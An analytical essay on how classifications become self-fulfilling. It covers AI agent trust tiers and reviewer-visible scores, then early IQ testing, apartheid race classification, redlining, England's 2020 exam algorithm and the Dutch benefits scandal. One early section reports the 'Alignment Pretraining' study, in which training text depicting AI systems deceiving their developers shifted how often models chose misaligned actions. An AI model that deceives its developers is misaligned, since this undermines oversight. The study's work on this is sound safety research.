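Some trust grades help create the facts that seem to justify them. HUMAN Security, a company that helps websites manage automated visitors, gives AI agents a High, Medium or Low trust level. According to its *About Agent Trust Levels*, every agent starts at Medium, and those that prove their identity cryptographically get High levels. The reasons for a Low level include evidence of abuse and "lack of market adoption". Sites typically allow agents with lower levels to do less, so a Low level can itself hold back adoption.

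A little-used agent leaves less evidence, which is a good reason to be uncertain about it. The same is true of any new agent, yet the company grades those Medium by default. Marking an agent down for being unpopular makes it harder for it to become popular, because sites will let it do less and users will prefer a rival that can complete the task, and its low adoption will then seem to confirm the grade.

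A low tier can also prevent an agent from producing the evidence that would raise it. Suppose the shop permanently drops any refund agent that makes a wrong payment in its first 20. An agent that errs on 2 per cent of payments has a 33 per cent chance of being dropped, after which it can't improve its record. A bad agent that errs on 10 per cent has a 12 per cent chance of surviving, but its later mistakes will show that it is unreliable. Mistaken distrust therefore tends to last longer than mistaken trust, which further use tends to correct. Sato makes a similar complaint about fixed credentials, under which a deserving agent must wait for a review that "may never occur".

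The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993) described how low expectations of a group can become self-fulfilling through incentives. In their model, workers decide whether to acquire a skill, and employers see only an imperfect test of it. If employers expect few members of a group to be skilled, they set a standard that makes the skill hardly worth acquiring, and few members acquire it.

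The same can happen to refund agents. Suppose two model families have suppliers that are alike in every way. One supplier in ten makes a sound agent regardless of the reward. For the rest, making a sound agent costs between $0 and $10,000, spread evenly over that range. A place in the top tier is worth $10,000 in sales. In testing, 90 per cent of sound agents and 20 per cent of unsound ones pass, and shops trust an agent only if it is at least 80 per cent likely to be sound.

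| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that shops believe are sound | 73% | 10% |
| Chance that an agent which passes is sound | 92% | 33% |
| What shops do | Trust agents that pass | Trust none |
| Supplier's gain from making its agent sound | $7,000 | $0 |
| Share of agents that suppliers make sound | 73% | 10% |

In family A, a sound agent is 70 percentage points more likely than an unsound one to reach the top tier, so soundness is worth $7,000 and every supplier that can achieve it for less will do so. In family B, soundness is worth nothing because even agents that pass aren't trusted. The shops are right about both families. An audit of family B would show that nine in ten agents were unsound, but not that the shops' own policy had caused this.

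Trusting every agent in family B would not help, because a supplier would again gain nothing by making its agent sound. Coate and Loury found a related danger in hiring quotas. Quotas can break the loop, but they can also lead employers to lower the standard so far that the group still has little reason to invest. To restore the incentive, shops would have to commit to trusting B's agents when they pass. Two-thirds of the agents they trusted would initially be unsound, so an individual shop would prefer to let others go first.

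A country list has the same weakness as the policy towards family B. If the only way to get off the list is to show that no foreign adversary controls the model, a Chinese developer gains no federal sales by making its agents harder to hijack. It may still make that improvement for its other customers.

### When reviewers can see the score

Under Sato's draft, a grade can also influence the evidence for the next one. When an agent asks for help, the person deciding the matter sees a summary of the agent's scores, including its judgement score. The judgement score then falls if that person approves very quickly and rises otherwise.

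The loop could lower or raise the score. The draft suggests that reviewers use the score to see whether an agent tends to ask about trivial matters. A reviewer who sees a low score may assume that the current request is trivial too and approve it in ten seconds, which lowers the score further. Another reviewer may take the low score as a warning, study the request and stop the action, which raises the score. Stopping the action would also count slightly against the agent's effectiveness score, because a person ended the session.

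Either way, the reviewer's decision is no longer independent of the agent's past score, so a run of such decisions is weaker evidence than the number of sessions suggests. Sato has a good reason to show the summary, since a reviewer with no background may trust a confident explanation from an agent that is often wrong. An operator could hide the scores in a random sample of cases and compare the decisions, which would keep most of that benefit. If reviewers approve similar requests faster when they can see a low score, the score partly measures its own effect on reviewers.

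### Whether descriptions of AI change AI

The philosopher Ian Hacking described how classifying people can change them. People who learn how they have been classified may live up to the category, resist it or organise around it, and the category then has to change too. Hacking called this a looping effect and contrasted people with quarks, which are unaffected by what physicists call them.

A model in use is like the quark in that its weights don't change when an operator puts it in a low tier. Its successors may be different, because developers train them on internet text, which includes much writing about how AI systems behave. If that writing mostly describes AI as deceitful, later models might learn to deceive.

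Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varying what their training text contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems chose misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers, and in the other's they chose aligned actions.

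The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
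|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding misaligned examples therefore had a small effect that did not spread. Removing existing writing about AI reduced misaligned choices in both sets, which is better evidence that such writing does harm. That comparison is imperfect, because the filter removed more than 9 per cent of the main training text and the team repeated other documents to fill the gap. Adding good examples had a large and consistent effect.

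Before releasing a model, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model given aligned examples chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The model given misaligned examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. They also report that other ways of adding misaligned examples did produce a lasting increase in misalignment.

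These models are small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting with real tools. The team wrote roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each scenario covered, far more than any natural debate would produce. The published error margins reflect changes in prompt wording, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the team retrained the models.

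The experiment also used descriptions of AI in general, so it did not test whether calling one maker's or country's models untrustworthy makes later models from that maker or country worse. The weak result for misaligned examples gives little reason to expect that it would. A developer worried about how training text portrays its models would probably gain more by adding examples of good conduct than by trying to suppress the criticism.

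## Sorting people by test scores, 1910 to 1930

Between 1910 and 1930 American psychologists used intelligence tests to rank immigrants, soldiers and whole nations. The tests descended from a scale that the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon made in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed special teaching.

### What Binet built

In 1904 the French education minister set up a commission on teaching children with intellectual disabilities. It decided that no child should move from an ordinary school to a special class without an examination, but didn't say how to conduct one. Doctors often disagreed on a diagnosis. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), a translation of their papers, cites a child whose successive medical certificates read "imbecile", "idiot", "feeble-minded" and "degenerate". Binet and Simon wanted a more exact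 method partly to protect children, since a place in a special class could "never be a mark of distinction".

Binet and Simon's 1905 scale was a series of short tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In another, the child had to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood by sight. In 1908 they matched the tasks to ages, so an examiner could say that a ten-year-old performed like a typical seven-year-old. The age whose typical performance a child matched became known as the child's mental age.

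*New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) said that a result described only the child's present state. The examiner was not to decide whether the child had been born that way or predict whether the child would improve. Strictly speaking, the scale did not measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities can't be laid end to end like lengths. It ranked children, which was enough to place them in classes. Binet also asked for a quiet room, a friendly greeting and an adult the child knew, because the result depended on the child's good will.

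Binet believed that the tasks measured "natural intelligence" apart from schooling, since they required no reading or writing. This assumption was fairly modest for children in the primary schools of Paris but much larger for adults from other countries. American testers kept it while dropping most of Binet's limits.

### Goddard at Ellis Island

Henry Goddard directed research at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for people with intellectual disabilities. He initially thought the age scale was too simple to work. When he tried it on the school's children, the results agreed with the staff's experience of them, and he became its main American promoter. By 1916 his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of a 16-page pamphlet condensing Binet and Simon's 90 pages. The agreement at Vineland was some evidence that the scale could sort children in that institution,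 but it didn't show whether the scale could sort adult immigrants who had just arrived.

In 1913 Goddard's staff spent two and a half months testing immigrants at Ellis Island, the inspection station in New York harbour. The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) describes how they chose their subjects. Government doctors first removed everyone they recognised as mentally defective. Goddard's staff then removed those who were obviously intelligent. That left 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians. Goddard later excluded eight children from this group.

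Goddard classed 83 per cent of the Jews, 80 per cent of the Hungarians, 79 per cent of the Italians and 87 per cent of the Russians as "feeble-minded", then a medical and legal term for intellectual disability. The first figure is 25 people out of 30. (The Survey calls these 30 Russians, but the numbers fit the Jewish group after the removal of five children.)

Goddard wrote in *Mental Tests and the Immigrant* (1917) that the groups were small and highly selected, and that the study did not determine the true percentage even within them. Later writers still often quoted the four percentages as his estimates for whole peoples. Goddard also wrote that one could hardly avoid the conviction that the average third-class immigrant had low intelligence, but his sample could not support that because it did not include the obviously intelligent.

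The questions help explain the results. Examiners asked immigrants to define a horse, a fork and a table, and gave full credit only for answers that went beyond the object's use. About 60 per cent failed, with answers such as "to ride on" for a horse, which is a sensible reply to a stranger's odd question, especially through an interpreter. Examiners also asked for the month and the year, which a farm worker who had just arrived by ship might have had little reason to track.

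The setting at Ellis Island was almost the reverse of the one Binet had recommended. *Mental Examination of Immigrants* (Mullan, 1917) reports that the average immigrant spent two or three hours there while officials checked whether he or she was fit to enter the country. Anyone questioned there had good reason to be afraid and to say little.

Translation can't be the whole explanation, because the psychologist who examined the group of 30 spoke their language. The test itself was also too severe. Lewis Terman, who made the rival Stanford-Binet test, estimated that about half of the adults who scored in the low-normal range on his test would have counted as feeble-minded on Goddard's (Snyderman and Herrnstein, 1983, *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924*).

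Goddard saw that the figures were hard to believe, but argued that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity". He rebuilt the scale from questions that at least 75 per cent of the immigrants had passed, but more than 40 per cent of the Jewish group still failed. He then called even this standard too low for future American citizens.

He was more careful about causes. He thought poor surroundings were a far more likely explanation than heredity, because immigrants of this kind had been arriving for 20 years without a noticeable rise in feeble-mindedness among Americans of foreign ancestry.

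The study had consequences before Goddard published it. Deportations for feeble-mindedness rose about 350 per cent in 1913 and 570 per cent in 1914 over the level of the preceding five years, and The Survey partly credits the experiment with impressing the problem on government doctors. Two years after the tests, Goddard's staff looked for 50 of the immigrants. They found two and heard news of three more, and all five were apparently doing well. Goddard rightly replied that so few cases could not contradict the test, but he had no other evidence of how the people he had classed as feeble-minded managed in ordinary life.

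### The Army tests

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes saw a chance to test people on a far larger scale. Yerkes (1918) says in *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* that committees of psychologists prepared the methods between April and August. Goddard was among them. By early 1919 the Army had tested about 1.7 million men.

Recruits who could read English took Alpha, a written examination of eight short tests. The others took Beta, which used pictures, numbers and designs. Men who scored badly on Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and men who scored badly on Beta were supposed to get an individual examination. Brigham admits in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) that "in the rush of examining" the testers could not recall everyone they should have.

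One part of Alpha tested general information, with questions such as these:

| Question | Choices |
|---|---|
| Crisco is a | patent medicine, disinfectant, tooth-paste, food product |
| The Pierce Arrow car is made in | Buffalo, Detroit, Toledo, Flint |
| The Brooklyn Nationals are called the | Giants, Orioles, Superbas, Indians |

The answers are food product, Buffalo and Superbas. A man who had grown up with American shops, cars and baseball had a clear advantage over an equally able man who had arrived from Naples three years earlier. Brigham replied that nobody had to know every answer, and that the average man got fewer than 15 of the 40 right. His reply rebuts the charge that one wrong answer marked a man as stupid, but the man from Naples would still do worse across the whole list.

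Beta was supposed to remove this disadvantage. An examiner on a platform mimed each task, and a silent assistant copied him on a blackboard. Orderlies then walked among the recruits saying "Do it", "Hurry up" and "Quick". The men had two minutes to trace a series of mazes. In other tasks they compared rows of numbers or matched digits with symbols, and one task showed pictures of objects with a part missing, including a tennis court without a net. A man who had rarely used a pencil, or had never seen a tennis court, was at a large disadvantage, though Brigham held that Beta was not an educational test "in any sense".

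Zero was the most common score among recruits on six of the eight Alpha tests. In a special group of 1,047 men born in English-speaking countries, 284 scored zero on the analogies test. Brigham was not surprised, because he thought that even understanding the instructions took intelligence. But a zero doesn't show whether a man reasoned badly, misheard the instructions or gave up.

### Scores that rose with years in America

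Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army tests, used the results to compare national groups. He converted every examination to a single combined scale, on which white men born in the United States averaged 13.77. For immigrants who had reported how long they had lived in the country, he found a steady rise:

| Years in the United States | Men | Average score | Share who took Alpha |
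|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 3,576 | 11.41 | 19% |
| 6 to 10 | 4,287 | 11.74 | 26% |
| 11 to 15 | 1,897 | 12.47 | 41% |
| 16 to 20 | 771 | 13.55 | 66% |
| Over 20 | 764 | 13.82 | 73% |

The natural reading is that men did better on the tests the longer they had lived in America. Brigham concluded instead that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the one before. The Army's report had left open whether the differences were real or "an artifact of the method of examination".

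In his main argument, Brigham compared the two group tests. He reasoned that if English and schooling explained the rise, it should appear in Alpha but not in Beta. Scores had risen by about 1.1 points on both, so he attributed the rise to inborn ability. This inference holds only if living in America could not improve a man's Beta score, which was the point in dispute. If familiarity with pencils, numbers and hurried examinations helped on both tests, both scores would rise without any difference in inborn ability.

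He also measured the two gains over different periods. He measured the Alpha gain from the newest arrivals to men with over 20 years in the country, but the Beta gain only up to the group with 16 to 20 years, where the Beta average was highest. Over the full period, the Beta gain was 0.8. Few long-settled men took Beta, so the difference may be due to chance.

A larger problem is that the average on the combined scale rose by 2.4 points, about twice the gain on either test. Most of the additional rise came from the growing share of men who could take Alpha, where scores were higher. If the longest-settled men had taken each examination in the same proportions as the newcomers, with their averages on each unchanged, their overall average would have been roughly 12.2 instead of 13.8. The rise was therefore closely associated with knowledge of English. Brigham could have answered that abler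 immigrants were more likely to learn English, but his comparison of Alpha with Beta provided no evidence of that.

The men's ages support the same conclusion. Brigham gives the upper age limit of the draft as 31, so anyone with more than 20 years in the country had arrived at age ten or younger. These men grew up in America and scored the same as men born there.

Brigham's explanation also fitted his own immigration figures badly. England and Germany supplied 30 per cent of immigrants in 1887–1897 but only 7 per cent in 1898–1902, yet the scores of immigrants from the two periods differed by just 0.27 points. The largest fall, 1.08 points, came between the arrivals of 1898–1902 and those of 1903–1907, although Austria, Italy and Russia together supplied 67 per cent of immigrants in both periods. Brigham noticed the mismatch and concluded that later immigrants from each country must also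 have been less intelligent than earlier ones. He couldn't check this directly because the Army's tables did not break down each country's immigrants by years of residence.

He considered whether less able immigrants had gone home, which would have raised the average of those who stayed. He rejected this with good reason, because only about a third left, and nearly all of them would have had to come from the bottom of the scale to produce so large a rise.

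Brigham then turned from countries to races. Following Madison Grant, a popular writer on race, he divided Europeans into "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" types and estimated how much "blood" of each type each country had. He wrote that he made these estimates "as a novice in the field of anthropology". He ranked the Nordic group highest and Black Americans lowest, and warned that racial mixing would lower the nation's intelligence.

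The psychologist Thomas Garth argued that a comparison of races was sound only if the groups had equal educational opportunities. Brigham called this view "misleading and unsound". Brigham argued that groups had built the schools they deserved, so comparing Black and white children with equal schooling would mean comparing superior Black children with inferior white ones. His argument assumes the inherited difference that the comparison was supposed to test.

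### Critics and a retraction

Yerkes praised the book in its foreword for offering facts instead of opinions. But Edwin Boring, a psychologist who had worked on the Army tests and read part of Brigham's manuscript, listed five other explanations for the results and judged that "the chances are that he is wrong". The anthropologist Melville Herskovits used an unpublished survey in *Brains and the immigrant*, published in *The Nation*, to point out that the highest-scoring nationalities generally came from countries with good schools. In a 1924 review that appears in Facing History and Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, the educator Horace Mann Bond warned that the tests had in many cases become propaganda and urged Black students to learn exactly how they worked.

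Brigham withdrew the analysis in 1930, in an article in the *Psychological Review*. He accepted that a test in English could fairly compare only people who had equal chances to learn English. He also concluded that the Army examinations did not measure a single ability, so he should not have combined their scores. He wrote that existing tests could not support comparisons between national or racial groups, and that his own study had been "without foundation".

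By then testing was a normal part of American schooling. Cronbach (1975) reports that some four million children had taken group tests within 30 months after the first one was published.

### The Immigration Act of 1924

The Immigration Act of 1924 set each country's yearly quota at 2 per cent of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1890. Most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived after 1890, so the Act sharply reduced immigration from those regions. Immigrants from those regions had also scored lowest on the Army tests.

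The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that the tests had helped to bring about the Immigration Act of 1924, and wrote that the debates in Congress "continually invoke the army data". But the Act's 32 sections do not mention intelligence, and Snyderman and Herrnstein found only one exchange about the tests in more than 600 pages of floor debate. In that exchange, a congressman from Tennessee cited the Army results and Emanuel Celler of New York disputed them.

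The tests came up a little more often in committee. An advocate of restriction told senators that Brigham's book was the most important ever written on the subject. The psychologist Leon Kamin later quoted the committee's chairman, LeBaron Colt, as recommending the book to his colleagues. In the fuller exchange, Colt called it very able but also told the witness that "we can not take them as a real test". The biologist Harry Laughlin gave the House committee a 206-page report on immigration, with six pages on intelligence.

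Snyderman and Herrnstein have much better evidence about the floor debates, and "continually" is plainly wrong. They admit that their search of the hearings was not exhaustive, and legislators may have absorbed ideas they never cited. But Congress had already set national quotas in 1921, before Brigham's book appeared, and its members talked openly about cheap labour and racial purity. The tests probably made some supporters of the Act more confident, but there is little reason to think the Act would have failed without them.

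### Carrie Buck

Mental tests affected people in state institutions more directly. In 1924 the psychologist Fred Kuhlmann wrote that tests "decide the fate of thousands of human beings every year" (quoted in Facing History and Ourselves, *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*).

Virginia sent Carrie Buck to its Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded in June 1924, when she was 17 and had recently given birth. Her mother was already there. Using versions of Binet's scale, the colony's staff gave Carrie a mental age of nine and her mother a mental age of just under eight. A new state law allowed the colony to sterilise inmates whose feeble-mindedness was hereditary, and officials chose Carrie for a test case.

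The low scores of Carrie and her mother could not show heredity, since the two had also shared poverty and little schooling. The state therefore sought evidence from Carrie's daughter, Vivian, who was about seven months old. A social worker testified that the baby had a look that was "not quite normal", and a eugenics researcher gave her a mental test and called her below average. Laughlin submitted a written opinion on the family without meeting any of them. Carrie's lawyer, a former director of the colony, called no witnesses.

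In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the law eight to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described Carrie, her mother and her daughter as feeble-minded, then wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Binet and Simon had used "imbecile" for a more severe disability than "feeble-minded", and had complained of doctors who confused the two. The colony sterilised Carrie that October. Her daughter, Vivian, later did ordinary work at school and made the honour roll once before she died at eight.

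### Where the inference failed

The argument from test scores to national policy failed at several steps, and Snyderman and Herrnstein's survey of the early critics shows that psychologists had identified most of them by 1924.

1. The scores did not isolate inborn ability. William Bagley found that draftees from states with more efficient schools did better on Alpha. The correlation could not prove that schools caused the difference, but Brigham had not ruled it out.
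2. The scores had less predictive validity for some groups than for others. G. C. Myers found that Beta forecast progress in an Army education programme less well for men who spoke a foreign language, and many of them did better than expected.
3. The samples did not represent the populations. Goddard had removed the obviously intelligent, and Percy Davidson pointed out that farm owners and independent businessmen were largely missing from the Army's data.
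4. The rise with years of residence did not show that immigrants were getting worse. Nobody had tested the same men on arrival and again years later, so the data could not separate the effect of living in America from a change in who came.
5. The averages did not describe individuals. On the Army's own figures, 12 per cent of Polish-born and 14 per cent of Italian-born draftees scored above the average for native-born white men, and a quota based on country of birth could not distinguish them from the rest.

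## Sorting people by official category and risk score

The intelligence testers at least examined the people they ranked, but governments have sorted people by race, address, school or nationality with little evidence about the individual. In South Africa, the United States, England and the Netherlands, this affected where people lived, whether they could get a mortgage, which university they entered and whether they fell into debt.

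### Race classification in South Africa

Under apartheid, the system of racial segregation that South Africa's government built up from 1948, race determined where people could live, work and go to school, so everyone needed one official race. Earlier laws had defined race inconsistently, so the same person could be "coloured" (the official term for people of mixed descent) when looking for work and "native" (African) when marrying. The Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) created a national register in which the Director of Census classified each person as white, coloured or native.

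The Act used appearance and reputation as proxies for race. People were white if they obviously looked white or were generally accepted as white, but those who looked white and were generally accepted as coloured were coloured. Posel (2001), in *What's in a name?*, explains that some members of parliament wanted to classify people by ancestry, but the system's designers thought tracing it would waste time and money. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, suggest another reason for not using ancestry. Nearly all white South Africans had some traceable Black African ancestry, so a strict rule would have removed most of them from the white group.

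Census-takers made the first race classifications under apartheid in 1951. Many were unemployed supporters of the governing party with little education, yet their decisions were usually final. They had no fixed list of criteria, and nobody reviewed their reasons unless someone appealed. In doubtful cases, officials pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it stayed there, or felt the earlobes, which they believed were softer in Africans. They treated sleeping in a high bed or playing rugby as a sign that a man was coloured, and sleeping in a low bed or playing soccer as a sign that he was African. One official claimed to recognise coloured people by how they spat.

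Much of the evidence was circular. A board in Cape Town counted a waiter's uniform as grounds for classifying the man who wore it as coloured, because coloured men usually did that work. Attending a coloured school could also count against a child who claimed to be white. One Cape Town girl studied by correspondence for eight years because her parents feared that sending her to a coloured school would weaken their case.

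Bowker and Star trace the confusion to a mixture of two kinds of category. Some categories have an exact definition that every member meets, while others group things by their resemblance to a typical example. The government wanted exact categories, with one race per person, but its officials judged by resemblance and could switch to exact definitions when it suited them.

Sandra Laing's parents were white, but her school expelled her at ten because she looked coloured, and she could then live with her family only if she registered as a servant. After two years of appeals she was officially white again, but white schools still didn't want her. As an adult she lived with a Black man and applied to be reclassified again so that they could live together legally. Officials also put a pair of twins in different categories. A child with an Indian father and an African mother could grow up in an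 Indian area, then have to leave home at 16 when they received an identity card that said "native".

The Act did allow appeals. A person could object in writing to a board of at least three people, chaired by a judge or magistrate, and then go to court. In *Pinkey v Race Classification Board* (1972), a man whom officials had classified as Chinese lost before the board and a lower court, then took his case to the appeal judges of the Supreme Court of South Africa. Few people could afford this, and the average wait for an appeal was 14 months. The Act originally set no time limit for objecting, but according to the encyclopedia article *Population Registration Act, 1950*, a 1956 amendment imposed a limit of 30 days.

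The same procedure helped informers. The Act opened a list of people's names, addresses and races to the public, and anyone could challenge another person's classification by paying a £10 deposit, which the state returned if the board upheld the challenge.

The boards made many mistakes even by the law's own standards. Bowker and Star cite a 1967 review which found that the courts had upheld the board in only one of ten reported cases about the merits of a classification. People with strong cases were probably the most likely to sue, so the boards' overall error rate may have been lower. In 1968, all 227 people who were reclassified from coloured to white or from African to coloured had asked for the change, but 34 of the 38 who were reclassified in the other direction had not.

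Bowker and Star say about 100,000 people applied for reclassification, whereas Posel calls appeals remarkably rare. Both may be right, because the state classified millions of people and not every application led to an appeal. Posel also warns that many people who didn't appeal may have been unable to, so the lack of an appeal is weak evidence that officials had classified someone correctly.

### Neighbourhood grades in the United States

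The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) was a federal agency that refinanced about a million mortgages between 1933 and 1936, when many Americans were at risk of losing their homes. As that work ended, it began grading neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk, from A (green on its maps) to D (red). Local estate agents and appraisers advised on the grades. They considered the age and price of the housing and the residents' race and national origin. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, quote the description of an area in Tacoma, Washington, that might have earned a low C if not for its Black residents and "low class Foreign families".

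The grade applied to every household in the neighbourhood, no matter how reliable a borrower each one was. Residents could not appeal, and few could find out their grade because the agency restricted access to the maps.

Historians and economists agree that race influenced the grades but disagree about how much. In *The HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) studied nine of the ten largest cities. More than 95 per cent of Black homeowners there lived in D areas, though 92 per cent of the homeowners in those areas were white. In 1930, at least five years before the first map, house prices were already 9 per cent lower on the D side of boundaries between C and D areas.

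Fishback and colleagues then looked for Black households clustered just inside a D area, as if someone had drawn the line to include them. They estimated that racial bias in drawing the maps could explain 4 to 20 per cent of the concentration of Black residents in D areas. Most Black families lived deeper inside neighbourhoods that already met the agency's criteria for high risk. The researchers emphasise that their estimate leaves out the discrimination in jobs, schools and housing that had helped to make those neighbourhoods poor.

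Aaronson and colleagues asked what happened to neighbourhoods after they received their grades. They compared areas within a quarter of a mile on either side of a boundary, where residents had similar access to jobs and transport. Because the two sides often differed before the maps, the study used three further comparisons:

1. It compared changes across the agency's boundaries with changes across other lines where the two sides had differed in similar ways before the maps.
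2. It looked separately at boundaries that the neighbourhoods' characteristics gave little reason to draw. The agency may have drawn some of these just to complete a shape on the map.
3. It compared cities just above and just below 40,000 inhabitants, because the agency mapped only the larger ones.

All three comparisons suggested that the maps did harm. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that between 1950 and 1980 the maps could account for 15 to 30 per cent of the gap in home ownership between C and D neighbourhoods, and 40 per cent of the gap in house values. The maps also seem to have increased segregation. Along the boundaries between B and C areas, they could account for about half of the gaps in home ownership and house values. Almost no Black people had lived on either side of those boundaries, so low grades could apparently hurt white neighbourhoods too.

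Fishback and colleagues object that local experts may have correctly seen which neighbourhoods were about to decline. Two pairs of streets could look alike in the census but have different prospects, in which case the map would not have caused the later difference between them. The comparison of cities is less open to this objection than the other two because it doesn't depend on where anyone drew a boundary, but it covers only small cities.

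A more serious difficulty is explaining how the maps could have affected lending. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, traced more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. The HOLC had made about 90 per cent of its loans before it began mapping, and about 10 per cent of its borrowers in Baltimore were Black, compared with 4 per cent of the city's homeowners. By contrast, among private mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the researchers found 25 to Black borrowers in Baltimore, one in Greensboro and none in Peoria. The FHA had avoided the same neighbourhoods before the maps existed, using its own data and methods.

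One exception was Morgan Park, a well-off and isolated Baltimore neighbourhood whose deeds barred white residents. There, 11 of 26 Black homeowners had FHA-insured loans. The agency would apparently insure a Black borrower who had a good income and lived in a securely segregated area.

Markley (2024), in *Federal ‘redlining’ maps*, calls the two sides "HOLC Culpablism" and "HOLC Scepticism", but their findings are more compatible than those names suggest. Aaronson and colleagues accept that nobody may ever know how far lenders used the HOLC maps. They also say that where HOLC and FHA boundaries coincided, their estimates include the FHA's effect. In Chicago, about 82 per cent of the population lived in areas with the same grade on both agencies' maps. The evidence that low grades harmed neighbourhoods is therefore stronger than the evidence that the HOLC's maps did so. Even if the 40 per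 cent estimate for house values is right, most of that gap had other causes.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. These grades were much more generous than past results, so Ofqual used a statistical model to keep the national distribution close to that of previous years.

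For each subject at each school, the model estimated what share of pupils should get a given grade:

share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. q and p are predictions for this year's pupils and the school's previous pupils, based on the national relationship between pupils' earlier exam results and their A-levels. r is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available.

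Suppose 10 per cent of a school's pupils had achieved an A or better, q is 30 per cent, p is 25 per cent and r is 0.8. Under the model, 14 per cent of this year's pupils can get an A or better, or seven in a year group of 50. The pupil teachers ranked eighth gets a B at most, however good their work. Similarly, if pupils at the school had often failed, a pupil at the bottom of the ranking could fail even though the teachers had expected a pass.

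Ofqual published the results on 13 August with an interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications in summer 2020*. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2 per cent. Many teachers had been optimistic, so not every lowered grade was an error. But when Ofqual tested the model on the 2019 exams, the model gave the exact grade for only about two-thirds of pupils, even in the subjects where it worked best. That test also used the pupils' real ranking in the exam, which nobody had in 2020. Ordinary exam grades are imperfect too, especially in essay subjects, but they depend on the pupil's own answers.

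The method was hardest on able pupils at schools with weak past results. It also favoured small classes, which are more common at private schools. Where a subject had five or fewer pupils, there were too few past results to use, so Ofqual kept the teachers' grades. For slightly larger groups it combined the two. Compared with 2019, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2 points at state comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual found no evidence that its model was systematically biased, but the small-class rule helped private schools, whether or not anyone intended it to.

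Pupils could not appeal against the model's grades, but their schools could on limited grounds, such as wrong data or past results that were a poor guide to this year's pupils. Shortly before results day, the government promised that pupils could appeal using their practice exam marks. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August it abandoned the calculated grades, and each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. About 38 per cent of A-level grades were then at A or above, compared with 25 per cent in 2019. The change protected pupils from being marked down by the model, but it left an advantage to schools whose teachers had graded most optimistically, and universities had more successful applicants than they had planned for.

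### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a computer model to score applications by their risk of being incorrect, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials did not learn why an application had scored highly, so they did not know which particular fault to check for.

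An incorrect application is also a poor proxy for fraud. A parent who recently arrived in the country may misunderstand a form without meaning to deceive. If foreign parents made more such mistakes, nationality could help the model predict errors but not dishonesty.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that the administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, which officials could check without scoring people by citizenship. The authority also found that the administration had kept records of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationalities when it no longer needed them, and had used nationality in searches for organised fraud. Amnesty describes one search in which officials examined all of the roughly 6,000 Ghanaian applicants because they suspected 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals. The authority later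 fined the administration €2.75 million.

Once officials suspected a family, they often stopped its allowance and asked for proof of contracts, childcare hours and payments. The family had to prove it was entitled to the money, sometimes without knowing which document was missing. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could mean repaying a whole year's allowance, which for some parents came to tens of thousands of euros. Officials denied ordinary repayment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. Families lost homes and jobs as their debts grew.

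Parents could object and then go to court, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule. Its judges could therefore uphold a ruinous debt even when they found that the parent had made a small mistake. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

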